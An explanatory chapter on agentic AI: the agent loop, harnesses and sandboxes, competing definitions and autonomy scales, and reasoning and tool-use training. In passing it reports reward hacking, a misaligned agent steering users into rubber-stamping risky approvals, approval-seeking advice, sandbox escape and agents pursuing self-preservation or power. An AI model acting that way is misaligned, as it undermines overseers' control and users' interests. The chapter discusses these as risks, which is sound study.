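# Agentic AI systems and communication between models

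## From chat models to models that act

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. With a chat model, a person writes, the model answers with text, and nothing further happens until the person writes again. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model is given a goal, chooses an action such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses again until it reaches the goal or something stops it. People disagree about exactly where chat models end and agents begin, but most definitions of an agent include the loop. As of late 2026, companies use agents for programming, research and office work, sometimes in large groups whose members send one another instructions and results.

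### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a text and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A token is usually a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary.

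A chat model generates a reply one token at a time. The model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it. Software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, which is why chat programs can show a reply growing on the screen.

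Running a model does not change its adjustable values, so nothing from one reply carries over to the next by itself. When a user sends a second message, the software typically supplies the whole conversation again, with the new message at the end. It therefore matters how much text the model can take into account at one time, which is called its context window. Bolin points out that the window has to hold the output as well as the input. Windows have become large. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, takes in up to 1 million tokens and writes up to 128,000, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words. Text that has dropped out of the window has no direct effect on what the model writes next.

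### Chat training and reinforcement learning

A language model that has only been trained on large amounts of text from web pages, books and code makes a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers fix this with chat training. They first train the model on example conversations with good answers, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. Then people compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict people's preferences, and they adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI described this method in early 2022 under the name InstructGPT.

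Chat training also teaches a model to treat parts of its input differently depending on their source. The input is still one long text, but labels divide it into parts. Bolin explains that each item in OpenAI's system has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The "system" role ranks highest, followed by "developer", "user", and finally "assistant", which is the model's own earlier output.

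The second half of that recipe is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Human preference is one possible source of the score. A program can also produce it, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running the code written for a coding problem. Typically, the model makes many attempts at the same problem, the program scores each, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones.

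Example conversations can teach a model only what the examples contain. Reinforcement learning can strengthen any habit that raises the score, such as checking a result before giving it or abandoning an approach that has stalled, even if nobody wrote a demonstration of it. It also works for training models to act, because an attempt can consist of fifty commands, with a single score at the end for whether the job got done. Its weakness is that it strengthens whatever earns a high score, including shortcuts that the designers never intended.

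### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary code around the model, and it does everything except produce the model's text. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model reasons at each step, while the harness runs commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

Bolin describes the loop in Codex. When a user types a goal, the harness puts it at the end of a longer text containing general instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, the rules on permissions and the folder the agent is working in. Codex's tools include ones for running commands on the computer, updating a written plan and searching the web.

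The model then writes either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it, such as display a particular file. The harness recognises the tool call, carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without a tool call and control returns to the user.

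When the loop ends this way, it means only that the model has stopped requesting actions. Its last message may report success, ask a question or be mistaken. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at every step, such as the output of a program, to judge its progress. The guide also notes that developers commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds.

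Because tool calls can do damage, such as deleting files, the harness normally runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the effects of the agent's actions. Codex's sandbox limits which folders the agent may write to and whether it can reach the network, and its settings determine when the agent must ask the user before running a command. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the command tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so a sandboxed agent may still have tools that can act outside the sandbox.

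The loop also takes a lot of computation, because the harness sends the entire history at every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the harness has sent about 5 million tokens in total. The model's provider can avoid most of the repeated computation by storing its work on the unchanged text. This works only if the old text is identical, so when a user changes the permissions halfway through, Codex adds a new message at the end instead of editing the old one.

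When a long job fills the context window, the harness usually performs compaction, replacing the history with a much shorter substitute from which the agent continues. This process loses details. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, that compaction can leave out why an earlier fix failed, which the agent needs to know to avoid trying it again. The announcement introduced an alternative in which the agent keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows.

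### One repair, done twice

Suppose a programmer has a website whose login code fails its tests. (Tests are small programs that run the code and check the results.)

With a chat model, the programmer copies the login code into the chat and asks what is wrong. The model returns a corrected version, perhaps explaining that the old code compared two dates the wrong way round. Outcome School's *How does Claude Code work?*, a beginner's tutorial, lists the programmer's chores: paste the code into the chat, copy the answer back into the project, run the tests, and copy the error into the chat if the fix does not work. The model cannot check whether its answer is right, and if the fault is in a file that the programmer did not paste, it can only guess.

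Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts from a shorter request: fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for developers, traces what could follow:

1. The model writes a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model writes tool calls to read auth.ts and the file that contains its tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
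3. The model writes an edit to auth.ts and a tool call to run the tests again. The harness makes the change and returns the new output: all three tests pass.
4. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

In the chat version, the programmer did the harness's job of carrying text between the model and the computer. When software does that job, the model's input includes the real error messages and files by the third step. If a test had still failed, the new error would have been part of the input for another try.

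A chat assistant and an agent may use the same underlying model. IEEE's overview *Agentic AI* calls the distinction between them "behavioral rather than architectural". Anthropic, for example, put Claude Fable 5.2 into its paid Claude plans and into Claude Code at the same time (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). But a chat model will not necessarily do well in an agent loop. Developers now train models for this kind of work, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments".

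Three passing tests don't prove that the login code is right, because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Anthropic therefore recommends that people review even code that passes, to make sure the change fits the rest of the system.

### From ChatGPT to teams of agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for most people it was the first language model they had used. Within months, people were trying to make such models act on their own. In the spring of 2023 many hobbyists tried AutoGPT, a program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, had it write its own list of tasks and ran it in a loop. Its demonstrations were striking, but it seldom finished anything substantial because runs went in circles, lost track of the task or built on an early mistake. Part of the problem was that errors compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and no error is repaired,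 a job of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time, and one of 50 steps about 8%. A useful agent has to make fewer errors or recover from them, and the models of 2023 were poor at both. Even so, IEEE's overview dates the present form of agent to that year, when longer context windows and reliable function calling (a model's ability to write tool calls in the exact format that software expects) made it practical to let a model control the loop.

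Reasoning models came next. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with an account of its training, in January 2025. Working through a problem at length helps with hard questions, and it also helps agents, which must keep revising their plans as results come in. Coding was the first field where this became widely useful. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the first version of its Codex command-line agent in April. Coding suited agents, as Anthropic had already explained in its guide, because automated tests can verify a solution and the agent can use the results to improve its next attempt. Most other kinds of work are slower or more expensive to check.

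During 2026, agents took on longer jobs and worked together in larger numbers. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that in the company's own tests the model could run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, in some cases more than a thousand. Franzen reports that an engineer at the software company Datadog, one of the early users Anthropic quoted at the launch, compared the model to an incident commander that sends faster models out to gather information.

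As of early December 2026, the leading models available to the public come from three American companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Google offers the Gemini 4 family, which includes Argon, Carbon and Neon. Which model ranks highest depends on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering.

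None of these models repairs programs as reliably as the login example might suggest. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, asks whether a model's change to a real open-source project is good enough for the project to accept. In the results that Franzen reports, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The research organisation Epoch AI tried something closer to ordinary employment and gave six models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among them, real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

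## What makes an AI system an agent

The loop is a useful test for an agent, but it doesn't settle every case, such as a program that runs in a loop but can do nothing until a person clicks "approve". Researchers were arguing about the word "agent" decades before language models ran in loops. Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey of the field, *Intelligent Agents*, repeats a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. There is still no agreed answer. Darous's 2026 article for the French data protection authority CNIL, *Agentic AI: what are we talking about?*, cites a February 2026 OECD report that lists about ten definitions.

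### Definitions from before language models

Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in some shared language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds in time to changes in them.
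- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding.

The strong notion also requires that people describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. But such descriptions fit almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham added that this description "does not buy us anything", because a mechanical explanation is simpler. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires beliefs and desires.

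Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. A popular textbook by Russell and Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it senses later.

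Two of these conditions rule out most programs. A payroll program reads data and produces payments, but the payments don't normally change what it reads next, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A coding agent's loop fits this definition well, because the output of each command becomes part of what the model reads next.

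### Agency by degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination, instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, uses the same four characteristics.

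*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2023, also finds no clear line between agents and AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4. It measures "agenticness" by how complex a system's goals are, how complex an environment it can handle, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it achieves its goals with little supervision.

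The two lists are similar, but an incompetent system can score differently on them. OpenAI's components mostly measure success. A clumsy agent with permission to delete a company's files would score low on them because it seldom achieves anything complex. It would score high on directness of impact, from the other list, which better reflects the risk to the company.

Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of the steps, even if a language model carries out each one, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and chooses its tools as it goes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides the same range of systems into five levels. At the first, the software only prints or passes on the model's output. At the second, the model picks between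 branches of a program; at the third, it picks a function and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven older definitions and extracted four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the one that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it is in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that it affects the world only through people. Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to goals that it generates for itself. Generality runs from one task to everything a human mind can do. They scored four systems:

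| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores describe whole systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile if developers give it different tools or deploy it in a different environment.

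### Levels of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts five levels based on what the user does, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

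| Level | User's role | What happens | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and calls on the agent for help | Invoking the agent, or approving its actions beforehand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work | Taking over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
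| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approving such actions and setting the conditions for asking |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | An emergency off switch |

As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Other scales use the same labels differently. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" at level 2 is the AI, but in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user.

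The two groups also disagree about where autonomy comes from. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, and define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. Both views have merit. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful, since a weak agent with nobody to help it will fail at hard jobs, but a developer can always give a strong agent less autonomy than it could handle.

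Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone and then adding help, starting with simple approvals, until its success rate passes a threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This method partly measures capability, since a weaker model with the same permissions will need more help.

### Four properties that people confuse

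Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency in their sense, because they affect only the product in front of them. Feng and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention, loosely understood, and carry it out, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does sums unsupervised all day. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

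Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, and generality is how many kinds of task it can perform. AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but not general, because it only plays Go.

The coding agent that repairs a website's login shows how each property can vary. If its user requires approval for every command, the agent loses autonomy, but the model is as capable as before. If the user disconnects the agent's web browser, the agent loses agency. Better training of the model in programming alone would make the agent more capable without making it much more general. These changes can have side effects. Without the browser, for example, the agent may also fail at more tasks.

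### Five hard cases

Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent because it senses the temperature, acts on it over time and so changes what it senses next. They accept this odd result as a risk of proposing any definition. The thermostat fails Wooldridge and Jennings' weak notion because it has no social ability. It also scores low on most of the graded scales, but not on efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign an efficacy score of 3 to any system with a small impact on a physical environment, so a thermostat would tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using tools. They describe these scores as rough guides, and the tie shows that efficacy alone is not a good measure of danger.

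Suppose a chat model answers a question about train times by searching the web once. It has completed one round of a loop by choosing an action and seeing the result. Anthropic treats a model with access to search as a building block of agentic systems, and Mitchell and colleagues would place this one a level below their "multi-step agent". Darous reports that the French research institute Inria requires autonomy in action, beyond access to information, which would exclude this model. Chan and colleagues would consider it slightly more agentic than a search engine. Their example of a much more agentic system takes a topic and compiles a literature review, deciding for itself which papers matter. The single search is a borderline case, but its classification matters little because looking up train times changes almost nothing.

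The classification matters more for a fixed pipeline of ten model calls. An insurer's software might have a model summarise each claim, compare it with the policy, draft a decision and so on, always in the same order, and then send the decision to the customer. Anthropic calls such a chain a workflow, however many calls it contains. It belongs at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model has no influence on the order of the steps. But if nobody checks the decisions, the pipeline has a great deal of autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, and it can wrongly refuse thousands of claims. It is easier to inspect than an agent, since a reviewer can read the code and list every kind of action it can take, but a company's safety rules would not cover it if they applied only to "agents".

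A coding agent whose user approves every command is clearly an agent by Anthropic's test, because the model chooses the commands. Under a strict reading, it fails Wooldridge and Jennings' condition of autonomy, because a person intervenes at every step. It doesn't fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' levels either. Approval before every action is a level 1 control, but at level 1 the user does the planning. Here the agent plans, as it does at level 4, where the approver hears only about consequential actions.

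This arrangement is safe only if the user reads each command and stops the bad ones, and someone who has already approved two hundred harmless commands may well click "yes" without looking. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, and they raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually lead an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

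The last case is a chat model without tools that steers one person's decisions for a year, such as whether to quit a job or leave a marriage. It is not an agent by Anthropic's test, and its impact is entirely indirect because the person carries out every decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale accounts for this influence better. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and do. A system that causes substantial and lasting change through people gets a 3, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

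It is hard to say whether such a model has a goal, though it wouldn't need to plan as a human does. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that even simple prediction algorithms can, depending on their training, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. A chat model trained on users' approval might likewise learn to give advice that keeps them coming back.

For safety, the most important difference among these definitions is whether they include what stands between a model's output and its effects. The same model with the same tools poses very different risks depending on whether a person reviews its output, and how carefully. It also matters whether anyone can predict the system's actions, and Anthropic's distinction is useful here. Whether the word "agent" applies matters much less, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility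 from people to the system.

### Are agents the next stage after chat?

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that OpenAI placed itself at level 1 at the time and described agents as systems that can spend several days acting for a user. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 already works for that long.

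"Organizations", the top level, means AI that can do the work of an organization. That could be thousands of agents sending one another messages, or it could be a single very capable system. Axios also noticed that the scale does not mention autonomy, and worried that OpenAI was only replacing one vague term with several others. So the scale does not show that communicating agents come next. That claim needs an argument, which usually has three premises:

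1. The same model can do more in a loop than in a chat.
2. Most of the value of AI lies in finished tasks, so companies will use agents widely.
3. Once agents are common they will have to deal with one another, and communication will become a bottleneck.

#### More work from the same model

The login repair supports the first premise, because the model could correct its work only once it had the test results. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a model that can browse the web and revise its searches based on what it finds may answer questions much more accurately than one that can't.

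Many tasks, such as answering a question about grammar, don't need an agent's loop, and people still use chat for them. Agents also typically take longer and cost more. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to choose the simplest design that works, and said that for many applications a single well-prepared model call was usually enough.

Models have improved a lot since then, but the advice about cost still makes sense. The survival of the chat window is weak evidence against agents, because developers have been putting agents behind it. According to Darous, ChatGPT could only produce text in November 2022, gained web browsing in March 2023, and gained a standard way to connect to outside applications in June 2025. A user can now type a request into much the same box, and the system may reply with a sentence or work for an hour. If agents are the next stage, they add to chat rather than replace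 it.

#### The value of finished tasks, and AI that does not act

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the second premise with radiology. A tool that classifies images may make a radiologist slightly faster, but a system that also compiled the reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions could free up far more time. There is also some commercial evidence. Anthropic mentions that several companies selling customer-support agents charge only when the agent resolves the customer's problem.

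In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reply that much of AI's value doesn't require agents. They fear that highly capable agents could pursue self-preservation or power as a means to almost any goal, and that people could permanently lose control of them. They propose a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part, a world model, would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug would work, for instance, the system would give a probability and its reasons, which scientists could use to choose their next experiment.

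Even a system's answers can affect events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election may help that candidate win. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They would also set its training objective independently of real-world interactions, so that training could not reward it for causing particular events.

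This research plan faces two difficulties. Explanations alone don't repair a website or answer a customer's email, so companies that want such work done will still want agents. It may also be easy to turn a good question-answerer into part of an agent. Even if the training objective were fixed, a programmer could write a harness that repeatedly queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries it out.

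Bengio and colleagues partly accept the first point, since one use they propose for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if that probability were too high. This would be valuable even if companies never give up agents. As an alternative to agents, the proposal is strongest in fields such as science and medicine, where people often want knowledge and can act on it themselves.

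#### Agents that meet

Feng and colleagues allow for the third premise, since the "user" in their levels can be another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent. They also expect the mix of levels in a group to matter. In a group of only level 1 agents, all would wait for someone to assign them tasks. A group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or check it.

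Communication could become a bottleneck if agents speed up work but not handovers. Suppose a project takes 90 minutes of work and 10 minutes of handing over information. If agents do the work ten times faster but the handovers take as long as before, the project takes 19 minutes, and handovers account for more than half of it.

It is hard to tell how common agents are, though, because "agent" is also a marketing word. Mitchell and colleagues found companies using it for everything from systems that answer a single prompt to multi-step customer support. The programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, but that number means little without a definition of the word. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned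 that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and quoted a British newspaper from 1992 that expected agent-based computing to be the next significant breakthrough in software.

The obvious remedy is to count only systems in which a model controls the loop. Many such systems exist in 2026, and some coordinate hundreds of others. But these groups mostly work for one user on one project, so they are less useful for predicting what will happen when agents that belong to strangers meet.

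Agents that work together don't always need to communicate much, either. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program from the 1990s that looked after a computer's files. Its four subagents wandered through the folders, compressed files, made backups and put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. They exchanged almost no messages because each could check the state of the system directly. Modern coding agents that share a folder can coordinate in a similar way. This works less well if the agents belong to different companies, which won't usually let outsiders read their files. The third premise is therefore more convincing for agents with different owners, and for work in which one agent needs the reasons for another's actions.

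#### How much freedom agents should have

Even if all three premises are true, giving agents full autonomy could be unwise. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control users give up, the greater the risks to people. An inaccurate model does limited damage if it picks one wrong tool, but if it controls many steps, its errors can compound. A third party who hijacks an agent can also use whatever access the agent has. They therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents and favour semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control.

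Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see exceptions. A user who doesn't understand very complex material may introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided, and an agent in a closed environment may be unable to harm anyone outside it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are limited.

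Part of the remaining dispute comes from differing definitions. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if its user can only watch it or switch it off, and they gave two research systems from before mid-2025 as examples. *Defining AI Agents* nonetheless states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. Mitchell and colleagues call systems fully autonomous if they can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, normally inside a sandbox. By that definition, an agent that can get out of its sandbox is closer to full autonomy than its developers intended.

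## Reasoning and tool use

In each round of its loop, an agent has to decide what to do next (reasoning) and then act outside the model (tool use). Neither ability is much use without the other. In the login repair, the model needed the test results to check its reasoning, and then had to reason about what they implied. Until about 2024, developers got both abilities mostly by writing careful prompts, but now they train models for them.

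### Why writing out steps helps

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps of calculation the model can do before producing a token. This limit is the same for hard and easy questions.

A model that must answer 37 × 48 + 19 × 26 immediately has to do both multiplications and the addition in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that 37 × 48 is 1,776, that number becomes part of its input, and later passes can use it. It can then write 494 for the second product and add the two to get 2,270. With L layers and T tokens of intermediate work, the longest chain of dependent steps can grow from about L to about L × T.

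In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed how intermediate text expands the range of problems that idealised transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, can solve. Without intermediate text, such a transformer can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. That probably excludes some simple-sounding tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a large graph. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the transformer can solve anything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its internal values, and training may not find that setting.

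In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a very large model at the time, and its score on a set of school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, because the working they wrote was fluent but wrong. The written working may not match what happens inside a model's layers, and researchers worry about whether it will stay readable.

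### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the best-known open account. Its most informative experiment was R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek built from a base model without chat training and without giving it worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then its answer. A program then rewarded each attempt for following this format and for giving a correct answer or code that passed its tests.

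DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares attempts at the same problem. If the attempts in a group earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, each gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probabilities of the tokens in right attempts and lowers those in wrong ones, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

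R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly planned its approach first, checked intermediate results and went back when an approach failed. Attempts with these habits were right more often, so training strengthened the habits.

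It is less clear whether training created the habits. Zichen Liu and colleagues at Sea AI Lab found similar self-checking in base models before any reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University counted the problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more when k was 1, but base models often solved more when k was in the hundreds. This suggests that training mostly made the models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. Researchers at Nvidia disagreed later in 2025, reporting that much longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions that the base model never found. Even if training only improves reliability, that matters for agents because they often get only one try at a task.

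R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that the partly trained model had produced and DeepSeek had filtered. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks because it expected reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well that its designers did not intend.

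R1 reasoned well but performed poorly as an agent. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse at function calling than the company's ordinary chat model, so training in mathematics and code had not also taught it to use tools well.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent for a morning train from Leeds to York on 3 December 2026. The harness has already put a description of a timetable tool into the model's context window:

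```
{"name": "find_trains",
 "description": "Lists direct trains between two stations on one day.",
 "parameters": {"from": "station", "to": "station", "date": "YYYY-MM-DD"}}
```

The model has never seen the program behind this description. It has to infer from these few lines when the tool would help and what to put in each field. It writes a request:

```
{"name": "find_trains",
 "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York", "date": "03/12/2026"}}
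```

The harness checks the request against the description, finds the date in the wrong form and returns the text "Error: date must have the form YYYY-MM-DD." The harness adds this text to the context like any other result, and the model writes the request again with "2026-12-03". The harness then runs the timetable program and returns a list of departures. The model picks a morning train and answers the user.

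The retry worked because the error message identified the fault. If the message had said only "request failed", the model might have changed the station names instead. Some harnesses prevent formatting errors by blocking any token that would break the required format, but this doesn't ensure that the value is correct. If the model had written "2026-03-12", the tool would have returned trains for the wrong day without any error.

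Retries can also do harm. If the connection drops after a tool has charged the user's card for a ticket, the model receives an error, tries again and buys a second ticket. Developers can avoid this by giving each purchase an identifier, so that the ticket seller recognises the repeated request and doesn't charge again.

### From ReAct to native tool use

The pattern of reasoning, acting and reading the result became widely known through ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. They left the model unchanged and gave it a prompt with a few worked examples, in which lines labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Observation" alternated. The model continued in the same format, while software carried out each action and filled in the observation.

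One of their questions was what device, apart from the Apple Remote, could control the program the remote was first meant for. The model's first written thought was to look up the remote, and the page mentioned a program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" failed but returned a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searched for that title and found the answer, the keyboard's function keys. It might have made up an answer if it couldn't search, and could easily have lost track of what it was looking for if it hadn't written down its thoughts.

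Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with reasoning alone and with acting alone. On questions that required information from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for reasoning without searches. In a sample of failures, invented facts caused 56% of those from reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common problem was faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same step. In a text game about household chores, the model's best success rate was 71% with written thoughts and 45% when it only acted.

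Prompting of this kind was fragile because a small change in the model's wording could stop the software from recognising an action. Toolformer, published by researchers at Meta in early 2023, instead trained the model to use tools. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included.

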